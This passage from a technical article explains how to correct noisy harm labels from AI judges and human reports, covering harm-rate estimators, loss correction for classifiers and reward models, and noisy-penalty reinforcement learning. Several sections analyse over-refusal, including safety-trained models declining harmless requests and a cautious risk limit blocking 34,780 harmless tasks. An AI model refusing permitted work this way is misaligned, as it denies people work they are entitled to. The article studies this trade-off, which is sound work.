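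A refined version, PPI++, starts from the auditors' rate and uses the judge's labels only to adjust it. It weights the adjustment by how informative the labels are. If the judge is poor, the weight is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the auditors.

Estimators based on the *efficient influence function*, a tool for finding the most precise estimate that the data allow, replace each label with the probability that a case with that label is harmful. In the earlier audit of the log, 80 percent of the tasks labelled harmful and 0.2 percent of those labelled harmless were actually harmful. The estimated harm rate is therefore 0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.002, or 0.6 percent. For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues prove that this method and the best-tuned PPI++ are equally precise in large samples. They also prove that plain PPI is less precise than either, and that Rogan-Gladen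 is the least precise unless the judge is perfect.

The researchers tested the methods on people's votes between answers from Claude Opus 4 and answers from three other language models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes. They used about a tenth of the votes as the audit sample and relied on two AI judges' verdicts for the rest.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
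| PPI++ or efficient influence function | 27–30 points |
| Plain PPI | 35–44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 points |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless for a quantity between 0 and 100 percent. The conditions were hard for the Rogan-Gladen estimator, with fewer than 50 audited votes and judges whose *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46.

The ranking assumes that the audited cases are a random sample of the cases whose harm rate the designers want to estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulates violations of this assumption, with a true rate of 50 percent in the cases of interest and from 25 to 75 percent in the audited ones. The judge's error rates were the same in both groups, and only the Rogan-Gladen estimator remained unbiased.

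Audits of rare harms often break this assumption, because designers deliberately collect or plant harmful cases. In the audit of 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless tasks above, the labels would mark 68 tasks as harmful on average, making the labeled harm rate 2.9 points too low. Plain PPI would add those 2.9 points to the 0.5 percent harm rate labeled in the log, giving an estimate of 3.4 percent, nearly six times the true rate. Weighting the cases can fix this if designers know how likely each one was to enter the audit, but planted harms have no such probability.

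Designers should sometimes skip the judge and count harms in randomly audited cases instead. If *m* and *f* are equal, Rogan-Gladen can be more precise than this count, with the same number of audited cases, only when *J* is above 0.71. At a true harm rate of 1 percent, both error rates would have to be below about 1 percent.

### Judges whose error rates are known only within a range

With few audited cases, estimates of *m* and *f* can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits both to plausible ranges set beforehand. Within those limits, it uses a form of *maximum likelihood* to find the values of *p*, *m* and *f* that make the observed data most probable. The data are the audited cases, which have both a human label and a judge's label, and a much larger set with only the judge's label.

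Shen and colleagues calculate these ranges from the audit. They start by assuming that every error rate is equally likely, then find the range that contains the true rate with 75 percent probability. If a judge missed 3 of 10 known harms, the range for *m* is 18 to 49 percent. If it missed 33 of 100, the range is 28 to 39 percent. More evidence therefore tightens the constraint.

In tests on toxic online comments and unsafe responses from a language model, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with PPI++ and the efficient-influence-function estimator. A version that fitted separate error rates to groups of cases divided by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to 23 percent on the comments and by more than 30 percent on the responses, with the largest gains where human labels were scarce. Since mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to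 the number of audited cases, a 9 percent reduction is equivalent to auditing about 10 percent more cases, and a 30 percent reduction to auditing about 43 percent more.

Using ranges introduces some bias when a range excludes the true error rate. Shen and colleagues analyse this bias for error rates fixed at a single wrong value and find that, when harm is rare, errors in *f* cause far more bias than errors in *m*. At a true harm rate of 0.6 percent, a one-point error in *f* causes about 166 times as much bias as a one-point error in *m*. Their theory does not cover the ranges they use in practice, which come from the same human labels as the final estimate.

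### Setting a limit when the rates stay uncertain

The audit that found two missed harms in 1,000 tasks left the miss rate *m* between 6 and 64 percent. Suppose designers can narrow this to between 10 and 60 percent and are sure there are no false alarms. A reported rate of 0.5 percent then means a true rate between 0.56 percent (0.5 / 0.9) and 1.25 percent (0.5 / 0.4). To be certain that the agent never accepts a true risk above 1 percent, they have to assume a miss rate of 60 percent and set the limit on reported risk at 0.4 percent.

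If *m* is really 10 percent, that limit holds the agent to a true risk of 0.44 percent, less than half of what its designers would accept. How much work the agent loses depends on how many tasks have a true risk between 0.44 percent and the level the designers would accept. Suppose that out of 100,000 tasks, 60,000 have a true risk of 0.2 percent, 20,000 have 0.5 percent, 15,000 have 0.8 percent and 5,000 have 1.5 percent. The table compares the cautious limit with a limit of 0.9 percent, which is correct if *m* is 10 percent.

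| Actual *m* | Limit on reported risk | Tasks carried out | Harms | Harmless tasks declined despite acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 95,000 | 340 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.4% | 60,000 | 120 | 34,780 |
| 60% | 0.9% | 100,000 | 415 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4% | 95,000 | 340 | 0 |

If *m* is 10 percent, the cautious limit prevents 220 harms but makes the agent decline 34,780 harmless tasks, or about 158 for each harm prevented. If *m* is 60 percent, the limit prevents 75 harms and blocks no acceptable work. Designers can use the same arithmetic to decide whether a larger audit is worth paying for. If a larger audit showed that *m* was at most 40 percent, they could raise the limit to 0.6 percent. The agent would then carry out another 20,000 tasks if *m* were actually 10 percent.

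Uncertainty about false alarms also makes the limit stricter than necessary. If *f* might be zero, the limit has to stay at 0.4 percent. But if *f* is actually 0.2 percent and *m* is 10 percent, the agent accepts a true risk of at most 0.22 percent, and if *f* is above 0.4 percent, it declines everything.

Planning for the worst case is unnecessarily strict when designers have a reasonable audit of both rates. When certifying a model's overall failure rate, Feng and colleagues subtract a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors from the limit on reported failures, which keeps the chance of passing a model that fails too often to about 5 percent. With the 1,100 audited tasks above, a true limit of 1 percent corresponds to a reported limit of 0.77 percent, which the margin lowers to 0.58 percent. An agent with a true harm rate of 0.72 percent would then be rejected about half the time, although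 it meets the true limit of 1 percent. With ten times as many audited tasks, the reported limit after the margin would be 0.70 percent, and only agents with a true rate above 0.89 percent would be rejected more than half the time.

In simulations by Feng and colleagues, all the practical methods, including versions of PPI, rejected more acceptable models than a test given the judge's exact error rates. They also warn that their margin relies on a normal approximation, which can be inaccurate when failures are rare. In the example above, only one false alarm is expected in 1,000 tasks, so exact binomial bounds would be safer.

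### Bayesian sensitivity analysis

A range treats every value inside it alike and excludes every value outside it. Designers who have some idea which values of *m* are more likely can use a probability distribution instead. The simplest method, *probabilistic bias analysis*, is to draw a value of *m* from the distribution, calculate the corresponding *p*, and repeat this thousands of times.

Suppose the reported rate is 0.5 percent, there are no false alarms, and every *m* from 10 to 60 percent is equally likely. The median true rate is then 0.77 percent, and there is a 20 percent chance that the true rate exceeds 1 percent, which requires *m* to be above 50 percent. If the designers think *m* is most likely to be about 20 percent, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at 10 and 60 percent, that chance drops to 5 percent. A longer log would change neither chance, because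 it contains no information about *m*.

A full Bayesian analysis also needs a distribution for the true rate. If every true rate is equally likely beforehand, the 20 percent in the first case becomes 28 percent, because a given reported rate is then more likely when *m* is high than when it is low. The result depends on the choice of distributions, so designers should try several and report how the answer changes. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) recommends doing this for every quantity that the data cannot determine.

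Mikhaeil and colleagues applied the approach to diabetes, using a survey that also measured blood sugar and so showed who had the disease. Earlier research had estimated that doctors miss 29 percent of diabetics without health insurance and 16 percent of those with it. If 10 percent of people in each group had a diagnosis, the true rates would be about 14 and 12 percent. Models trained on diagnoses alone underestimated the risk in both groups. When they built those earlier estimates into the model, its predictions closely matched the true rates.

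This worked because the outside estimates were good. In a simulation of crime and arrests, wrong assumptions about how arrests reflect crime made predictions less accurate. A wrong assumption about how crime relates to how heavily a neighbourhood is policed also made the errors differ systematically between neighbourhoods.

### Applying error rates to another system or period

Corrections fail most often when designers measure error rates in one place and use them in another. Goldstein and colleagues published error rates that illustrate this danger when they estimated how many of a health centre's 3,773 patients had chronic hepatitis C. The records listed the infection for 77 patients (2.0 percent), and the researchers confirmed it in 47 of them. Tests found 5 cases among 341 patients from a later group who had no recorded infection. A probabilistic bias analysis based on these figures estimated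 the true rate at 2.6 percent (range 1.3 to 4.8 percent).

That estimate is reasonable if the later group resembles the earlier one. But Goldstein and colleagues also pooled the two samples to calculate a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 8 percent, and suggested these might be useful for sensitivity analyses in other settings. Pooling introduces verification bias because they checked every patient with a recorded infection but only a small sample to represent those without one. Weighting the samples gives a miss rate of about 54 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 0.8 percent. With the pooled rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimate for the health centre itself would be −7.5 percent.

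Even carefully measured rates can go out of date. Suppose designers correct a new log with the old *m* and *f*, but the rates have changed to *m*′ and *f*′, with a Youden index of *J*′. The corrected rate is then

(*J*′/*J*)*p* + (*f*′ − *f*)/*J*.

If *m* rose from 33 to 47 percent for the file-deletion agent, perhaps because the agent had moved towards archives, a true harm rate of 0.6 percent would look like 0.47 percent. If *f* rose from 0.1 to 0.3 percent instead, the same true rate would look like 0.90 percent.

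Comparing two systems is even riskier, because an error in a shared correction can affect one system more than the other. In Fiedler's biology test, a shared correction put the better model 33 points behind. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave an estimated difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put the better model ahead, but by about 15 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction was worse than none when the judge's *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other.

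Designers can test whether a correction still holds before relying on it. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) recommend auditing about 50 to 200 outputs from each new policy and checking whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, designers should redo the correction or stop reporting an absolute rate for that policy.

Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a cheap AI judge's quality scores on one language model's answers, then applied the same calibration to four other versions. It held for a repeat run of the same model, a larger model and one with a different system prompt, but it overestimated the quality of a version that gave deliberately unhelpful answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores treated as true came from a stronger AI model, so the test could not detect mistakes that model shared with the judge. Errors in opposite directions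 can also cancel out and leave the average correct.

A sample of 200 is much too small for rare harms. It would contain no harms 30 percent of the time if the true rate were 0.6 percent, and 9 percent of the time if the rate were twice that, so finding none would hardly distinguish the two rates. Designers of the file-deletion agent would do better to plant about 80 known harms both before and after each substantial change, the same number they need for each action when comparing two actions.

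## Correcting the training of harm classifiers and reward models

The corrections in the previous section apply to the harm rate of a whole log, but a filter or a reward model has to score each case. When errors are uniform, designers can leave training unchanged and move the threshold on the model's predictions from *t* to *f* + *Jt*. But a reward model's scores are used in further training without a threshold, and errors often vary between cases.

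The alternative is to build *m* and *f* into the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises. Patrini and colleagues analyse two ways to do this. *Backward correction* changes the loss that each label produces, and *forward correction* changes the model's prediction before the loss compares it with the label.

### Backward correction

Suppose a model predicts a probability of harm for each case. The usual loss, called log-loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Call it ℓ₁ if the label is "harmful" and ℓ₀ if it is "harmless". Backward correction replaces these with two new losses, *L*₁ and *L*₀. A truly harmful case gets the label "harmful" with probability 1 − *m* and "harmless" with probability *m*, and its average loss should equal the loss it would have with a correct label. The same should hold for a truly harmless case, so

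(1 − *m*)*L*₁ + *mL*₀ = ℓ₁ and *fL*₁ + (1 − *f*)*L*₀ = ℓ₀.

Solving the two equations gives

*L*₁ = ((1 − *f*)ℓ₁ − *m*ℓ₀) / *J* and *L*₀ = ((1 − *m*)ℓ₀ − *f*ℓ₁) / *J*.

The corrected loss, averaged over the noisy labels, therefore equals the loss on clean labels. Patrini and colleagues prove this for any number of classes.

Suppose *m* is 40 percent, *f* is 10 percent and the model predicts a 20 percent chance of harm. The ordinary loss is 1.61 for a "harmful" label and 0.22 for a "harmless" one. The corrected losses are 2.72 and −0.05. A truly harmful case is labeled "harmful" 60 percent of the time and "harmless" 40 percent of the time, so its corrected loss averages 1.61, the ordinary loss for a correct label. A harmless case is labeled "harmful" 10 percent of the time and "harmless" 90 percent of the time, so its corrected loss averages 0.22, which also matches the ordinary loss for a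 correct label.

With log-loss, this is equivalent to replacing each label with (label − *f*) / *J*, which is the Rogan-Gladen formula applied to a single case. Here the labels 1 and 0 become 1.8 and −0.2.

The negative loss is a problem because no model can predict a harm probability of −0.2. The ordinary loss on a "harmless" label levels off at zero as the predicted harm approaches zero. The corrected loss keeps falling, to −0.54 at a predicted harm of 5 percent and −0.91 at 1 percent, so lowering the prediction always reduces the loss on that label. On average, false alarms should cancel this reduction, because one in ten harmless cases has a "harmful" label and the loss on those labels rises fast enough to offset it.

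That balance can fail when a large network memorises the label of each case. The network then predicts almost no risk for every case labelled "harmless" and almost certain harm for every case labelled "harmful". The corrected loss falls without limit, while the model learns the errors that the correction was meant to remove. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, calls the underlying difficulty the "memorization paradox". The proof that the corrected loss is right on average assumes that, given the true outcome, the model's prediction does not depend on whether the label is wrong. That assumption fails once the model has memorised the labels.

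Stopping training early can limit the damage, and so can a weaker correction. When *J* is small enough to make the division unstable, Patrini and colleagues suggest blending the measured error rates with rates of zero. In the example, an equal blend would give error rates of 20 and 5 percent and labels of 1.27 and −0.07. Some of the original bias would remain, but individual labels would have less influence.

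### Forward correction

Forward correction keeps the loss unchanged and uses the formula for reported risk to convert the predicted harm into the probability that the *label* is "harmful". The loss then measures how well this probability fits the labels. The model can achieve the best fit only by outputting the true risk.

In the example, a predicted harm of 20 percent stays at 20 percent after conversion, because that is the break-even point for these error rates. A prediction of 5 percent becomes 12.5 percent. The converted figure always lies between 10 and 60 percent, so the loss is never negative and never exceeds 2.30.

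| Predicted harm | Backward loss, "harmful" label | Backward loss, "harmless" label | Forward loss, "harmful" label | Forward loss, "harmless" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.72 | −0.05 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 5.35 | −0.54 | 2.08 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 8.28 | −0.91 | 2.25 | 0.11 |

Forward correction has a weaker guarantee. The best possible model is the same as with clean labels, but the loss for other models may be wrong on average.

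Patrini and colleagues tested both methods by flipping labels in standard datasets. The test most like a harm log used film reviews sorted into two classes, with 40 percent of the labels flipped in one class and 5 percent in the other. One network trained on these labels was 58 percent accurate without correction, 82 percent with backward correction and 81 percent with forward correction. It was 87 percent accurate when trained on the unflipped labels.

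Forward correction did much better on harder image tasks. With 100 classes and 60 percent of labels flipped, accuracy was 17 percent without correction, 37 percent with backward correction and 68 percent with forward correction, about the same as with unflipped labels. With only 20 percent flipped, accuracy was 54 percent with backward correction, lower than the 64 percent without correction. Patrini and colleagues suspect that backward correction makes the loss harder to minimise, since in theory both methods should reach the same model given unlimited data.

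All these figures assume that the designers know the error rates. When Patrini and colleagues instead estimated the rates from the noisy labels, accuracy with forward correction on the hardest image task fell from 68 to 16 percent, slightly lower than with no correction.

### Separate error rates for each action

A single pair of error rates cannot correct labels whose error rates differ between actions. In the file-deletion example, the reported risks are 4 percent for project files and 3 percent for archives, and the overall miss rate is 30 percent if the agent takes both actions equally often. Correcting with that rate divides both reported risks by 0.7, which gives 5.7 percent for project files and 4.3 percent for archives. The average is right, but the archives still look safer. Using each action's own miss rate gives the true risks of 4 percent for project files and 6 percent for archives.

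Guerdan and colleagues apply backward correction in this way, with separate error rates for each action. They also correct for an earlier policy's choice of which cases received which action. They weight each case by the share of all cases that received its action, divided by the chance that a similar case would receive that action. Suppose half of all tasks were archive deletions, but the agent chose the archive for large folders only one time in ten. Each archive deletion of a large folder would then count five times.

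The method requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and that every case had some chance of receiving each action.

In a new analysis of the US health programme that used patients' costs as a stand-in for medical need, Guerdan and colleagues show how much the error rates can differ between enrolled and unenrolled patients. Among patients outside the programme, cost had a false-alarm rate of 37 percent and a miss rate of 39 percent. Among those enrolled, the rates were 64 and 13 percent, probably because closer supervision leads to more spending. The Youden index is nevertheless almost the same in both groups, at 0.24 and 0.23.

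The correction depends on accurate error rates. In simulations with 60,000 cases, averaged over five pairs of error rates, a model trained on perfect labels was right 77 percent of the time. The corrected model reached 74 percent when it used the true error rates, but only 67 percent when it used rates estimated from the labels. A model that separated the actions but ignored label errors reached 65 percent.

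The estimates came from the cases with the lowest and highest reported risk, on the assumptions that some cases are certain to be harmless and others certain to be harmful. Both assumptions were true in the simulation, but few file deletions are certain to do harm. Guerdan and colleagues also let designers replace one of these assumptions with a known average harm rate, which an audit of each action can supply.

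### CleanRM: separate error rates for each case

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate a separate pair of error rates for every response. A pair of rates cannot be found from one noisy label, so they also use a small set of clean labels. The method has five steps:

1. A small network reads each response and guesses its *m* and *f*.
2. These guesses turn each noisy label into an estimate of the true one, with the formula (label − *f*) / *J*.
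3. An algorithm pairs the noisy cases with the clean ones at the lowest total cost, a technique called *optimal transport*. A pairing costs more if the two responses differ in meaning or if the estimated label differs from the clean one.
4. Training adjusts the network's guesses to lower this cost, and steps 1 to 3 repeat.
5. The reward model then trains on all the noisy labels with backward correction, using each response's own rates.

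Comparing meanings as well as labels matters because, without it, the overall share of harmful labels could match the clean set even if the individual estimates were wrong. The proof that the method finds the right rates assumes that the clean set has both harmful and harmless examples close to every response, which is a strong requirement when harm is rare.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three datasets. They kept 5 percent of the training labels clean and randomly flipped some of the others. The chance of a flip depended on the score each case received from a model they trained on the clean labels. The table gives R-squared, the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model's predictions explain. A negative value means the model does worse than predicting the average every time.

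| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Backward correction, one error rate for all labels | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Forward correction, separate rates for each case | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CleanRM (backward correction, separate rates) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The second row slightly understates how well single-rate correction can perform, because it uses the same rate for misses and false alarms. GLC, an older method that uses clean labels to estimate one set of rates for the whole dataset, reached 0.70 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The strongest competing method, TrainRef, reached 0.77.

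Backward correction beat forward correction for the reward model, contrary to most of Patrini and colleagues' results. Early stopping and small output networks may have kept the model from memorising labels, but neither paper tests this. Designers would do well to try both corrections.

Five of the rivals had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM on PKU-SafeRLHF. However, a model can lower this error by rounding its predictions towards 0 or 1. Accurate probabilities are more useful for a risk limit, so R-squared is the better measure.

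Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train two language models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, had a safety score of 0.67 with the uncorrected reward model and 0.79 with CleanRM on HarmBench, a set of attempts to provoke harmful responses. The score is the share of responses that an automated judge called safe, and the judge was instructed to count every refusal as safe. The models weren't tested on harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from over-refusal.

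The simulated noise also leaves the hardest cases untested. A reward model's score determined how likely each label was to flip, so another reward model could learn the pattern of errors from the text. Real errors may depend on facts that the text does not contain, such as whether anyone has looked in the archive yet. The "clean" labels were the datasets' original ones, so any mistakes the original raters shared would count as correct in both training and the final test. Pan and colleagues also do not compare CleanRM with a model trained on the clean labels alone, which would show how much the noisy labels add.

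### Rare cases

Corrections work best on common kinds of case. Liu analyses networks that memorise the mix of labels each kind of case received. Loss correction very probably brings the prediction closer to the truth for kinds of case that appear often, but it has a substantial chance of moving the prediction further away for those that appear only a few times.

This happens because correction exaggerates whatever the labels show. Suppose the error rates are the same as in the earlier example, 40 percent misses and 10 percent false alarms, and a harmless kind of task appears three times in the log. The chance that at least one label is a false alarm is 27 percent. If exactly one is, a network that memorises the labels predicts a risk of 33 percent, and correction raises this to 47 percent. If the task appears 100 times, correction makes the prediction worse only when there are more than 20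 false alarms, which happens less than 0.1 percent of the time.

The overestimates for some rare tasks would balance the underestimates for others, except that a predicted risk cannot be negative, so the underestimates stop at zero. Averaged over every possible set of three labels, correction raises the predicted risk of the harmless task from 10 to 14 percent. For a task that always does harm, it improves the prediction from 60 to 78 percent. An agent trained this way would catch more rare harms but also decline more rare tasks that are safe.

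Liu suggests *label smoothing* as a safer choice for rare cases. It mixes each label with an uninformative one, turning 1 and 0 into, for example, 0.9 and 0.1. This makes the model less confident in a handful of labels that may be wrong. The method needs further adjustment when the harm limit is low, because a predicted risk of 10 percent for tasks with no recorded harm would exceed a limit of 5 percent.

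### Filtering out suspect labels

Designers who don't know the error rates can try to remove the wrong labels, as Pan and colleagues do in SelectiveRM, the predecessor of CleanRM. Like CleanRM, it pairs the model's predictions with the labels of similar responses, but it can leave a fixed share of the data unpaired. The labels that conflict most with those of similar responses drop out of training. In tests with simulated noise, the method worked best when the share it left out was close to the share of wrong labels.

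On PKU-SafeRLHF, filtering raised R-squared from 0.64 to 0.77. It had a small effect on the trained language models, raising the HarmBench safety score from 0.73 to 0.75 for one model and from 0.95 to 0.97 for another. In the later CleanRM experiments, which tested both methods under the same noise, SelectiveRM reached 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF and CleanRM reached 0.80.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that filtering assumes correct labels are more consistent with one another than wrong ones. When harm is rare, the reverse can be true. Suppose 60 of 1,000 archive deletions do harm and people report 30 of them. If nothing in the log distinguishes the harmful deletions from the rest, each of the 30 correct reports conflicts with hundreds of similar tasks labelled "harmless". A filter that removes the most inconsistent 3 percent of labels would remove those 30 reports and keep the 30 unreported harmful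 deletions labelled "harmless". The model would then learn that deleting archived files carries no risk.

A filter is therefore most useful against scattered labeling errors in data where both labels are common. Before using one, designers can check whether it removes a much larger share of "harmful" labels than of "harmless" ones. If it does, people should examine a sample of the removed labels first.

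### Relabelling

Relabelling replaces suspect labels instead of discarding them, but choosing which labels to re-examine can introduce a new bias. Suppose the designers of the file-deletion agent check only the 59 tasks labelled "harmful" in the original log of 1,000. They would correct all 19 false alarms but none of the 10 missed harms. Under a 5 percent limit, the agent's tolerance would rise from 3.8 percent, which is too strict, to 6.3 percent, which is too loose.

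Lyu and Rahmani (2026) show in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* how a modest number of changed labels can affect a trained model. They used a language model to describe requests and responses with a fixed list of attributes, such as the topic and whether the request asks for step-by-step instructions. Eight written rules then turned the attributes into a verdict on each response, and the response with the better verdict in each pair was labelled as preferred. Because the attributes are recorded, anyone can trace a label to the judgement behind it.

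In an earlier version, the language model read the request together with each response. In 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same request differently depending on which response came with it. Lyu and Rahmani then had it read each request once, without the responses. This reversed 65 of the 465 training labels, or 14 percent.

Researchers trained the language model Gemma-4-12B on each set of labels, with five runs per set, and measured how often it refused two kinds of request.

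| Labels used for training | Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Original labels | 43.8% | 84.7% |
| Revised labels | 40.8% | 85.0% |

Training on the revised labels lowered refusals of harmless requests by 3.0 points (95 percent interval, 1.8 to 4.2). The difference in refusals of harmful requests was too small to distinguish from chance. In a second comparison, the same language model judged 443 of the pairs without the rules and disagreed with 93 of the revised labels. Training on these judgments raised refusals of harmless requests by 5.1 points compared with training on the revised labels, again with no detectable difference for harmful requests.

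These results show that the labelling procedure affects over-refusal, but not that the revised labels are correct. Nobody checked the 65 reversed labels against human judgement. Lyu and Rahmani did compare the language model's attributes for 200 other requests with the votes of six people. The model wrongly marked a request as asking for step-by-step instructions 43 times, and never missed one that did. Repeating the attribute step with two other language models reversed 40 of the revised labels with one model and 46 with the other. The measure of refusal is also crude, since it is based on typical refusal wording in the first 400 characters. A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still give a safe answer.

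### Choosing a method and checking the result

The right method depends mainly on what the designers know about the errors:

| What the designers know | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| *m* and *f*, which are the same for all cases | Move the threshold, or use forward correction if the scores feed into further training |
| *m* and *f* for each action, from separate audits | Backward or forward correction with each action's own rates |
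| Clean labels for a random sample, with harmful and harmless examples of every kind of case | Separate rates for each case, as in CleanRM |
| Errors are scattered, and most labels on similar cases are right | Filtering |
| One kind of case has bad labels, but the error rates are unknown | Relabelling all cases of that kind with a better method |

Whichever method designers choose, they need a final test on clean cases that they did not use for training or for estimating the error rates. For each action and type of case, they should report the share of harmful cases that the model lets through and the share of harmless ones that it declines. A model that catches all of 60 harmful cases could still have a true miss rate of nearly 5 percent.

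When a system has a risk limit, developers should separately check the cases just below that limit. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and the agent accepts 1,000 tasks with predicted risks between 4 and 5 percent. About 45 of them should turn out to be harmful. If the number is much higher, the agent is accepting more risk than the limit allows, even if its average error over all tasks is small.

The harmless cases should include some that closely resemble harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed only the harmful intent from harmful requests used to train models to refuse. For instance, a request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused 4 percent of these harmless requests before training, and 71 percent after training on the original harmful requests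 and a large set of ordinary harmless ones. The trained model refused only 45 percent of looser rewordings, so a test with less similar requests would have understated the problem.

This kind of over-refusal can arise even when every label is right, so correcting label errors would not prevent it. Xue and colleagues reduced it by training on 248 harmless examples built from the harmful requests, instead of about 22,000 general ones. On a separate set of difficult harmless requests, the refusal rate fell from almost 100 percent to 59 percent. But on one set of harmful requests, the share the model did not refuse rose from 1 to 8 percent.

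Because of this trade-off, a corrected model may miss less harm only because it declines more cases. Designers can check this by lowering the uncorrected model's threshold until both models decline the same share of harmless cases, then comparing how much harm each misses. If the label errors were uniform, the two should miss about the same amount, since correcting uniform errors doesn't change how the model ranks cases. If the corrected model still misses clearly less harm, the correction has probably fixed errors that varied from case to case.

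## Correcting reinforcement learning with misreported penalties

A system that learns by trial and error receives its harm labels as penalties, usually one step at a time. If designers know *m* and *f*, they can correct each penalty by replacing the label with (label − *f*) / *J*, as in backward correction for a classifier. This changes the penalty for a recorded harm from λ to λ(1 − *f*)/*J* and gives a step with no recorded harm a small credit of λ*f*/*J*.

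Suppose the file-deletion agent normally loses 20 for each recorded harm, with *m* at 20 percent and *f* at 2 percent. After correction, it loses 25.1 for a recorded harm and gains 0.51 for a task with no recorded harm. When a task does harm, the agent receives the penalty 80 percent of the time and the credit 20 percent of the time, so it loses 20 on average. For a harmless task, the penalty and credit average out to zero. The agent therefore accepts a task worth 1 up to a true risk of 5 percent, as its designers intended.

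The credit should apply only to tasks that somebody could have flagged. If the agent declines a task and nobody can raise a false alarm about it, *f* is zero and there is nothing to offset. If designers give the credit anyway, the agent receives 0.51 for doing nothing. It then accepts a task worth 1 only if the risk is at most 2.4 percent, which is further from the target than the 3.8 percent it would accept with no correction.

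If total cost is limited to *d* and all episodes have *H* steps, correcting every label has the same effect as changing the limit to *fH* + *Jd*. If episode lengths vary, correcting the labels works better, because it adjusts for false alarms only on the steps that took place.

### More variance, and more data

The corrected penalty is right on average, but it varies more than a penalty based on perfect labels. The variance of a corrected label is *q*(1 − *q*)/*J*², compared with *p*(1 − *p*) for a perfect one. With the same error rates as above:

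| True risk | Variance, perfect labels | Variance, corrected labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0913 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0444 | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0334 | 33 |

The ratio is roughly how many times as much data the agent needs to estimate an action's risk as accurately as it could with correct labels. At low risks, false alarms cause nearly all of the extra variance. The need for more data comes from the label errors rather than the correction, because the correction multiplies the noise and the real differences between actions by the same factor.

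Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action, still finds the best policy when it learns from corrected rewards. Their upper limit on the data it needs is proportional to 1/*J*², which rises from 1.6 when *J* is 0.78 to 25 when *J* is 0.2. They suggest blending corrected and recorded rewards, which lowers the variance but adds some bias.

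They also trained agents on five Atari games with randomly altered rewards. At a medium noise level, correction raised the total score by 120 percent with known error rates and by 81 percent with estimated ones. The gains were uneven, and with estimated rates the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

Their way of estimating the rates does not suit most harm labels. It treats the most frequently recorded reward for an action in a given situation as the true one, so it works only if the true reward never varies. If archive deletions do harm 6 percent of the time, the most common label is "harmless", and the method would count every correct report of harm as a false alarm.

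### Noise-corrected GRPO

GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same problem, cancels this correction. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant *f*, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor *J*. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) offers two solutions. The first uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The second estimates how much of the spread in rewards comes from label errors, subtracts that part, and divides by what is left.

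They tested the correction on maths and programming problems, where *m* is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and *f* is the share of correct answers that do not. Some runs used random flips at known rates. Others used one of three existing reward models, each with a single pair of error rates measured on part of the training data. The table shows some of the results with Dr. GRPO.

| Trained model and source of reward | *m* | *f* | Correct answers, uncorrected | Correct answers, corrected |
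|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, maths, random flips | 10% | 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, maths, random flips | 40% | 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths, random flips | 10% | 20% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, maths, reward model | 2% | 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths, reward model | 2% | 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, programming, reward model | 53% | 23% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
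| Llama-3.2-1B, programming, reward model | 53% | 23% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The smaller gains may be due to chance. In another test with ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but not the standard deviation. In theory this changes nothing, because GRPO cancels the correction. Yet accuracy fell from 76.5 to 72.8 percent with one reward model and rose from 72.4 to 73.1 percent with another. They interpret the fall as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary, but it could equally mean that results vary by almost 4 points from run to run. Removing bias also cannot explain why the corrected Llama model in the third row beat the 65.7 percent that Llama reached when trained with perfect rewards.

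When the same two error rates apply to all answers, the correction in Dr. GRPO only multiplies the reward signal by 1/*J*. This restores the reward's strength relative to the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Designers who don't know their error rates might get much of this benefit by reducing that penalty.

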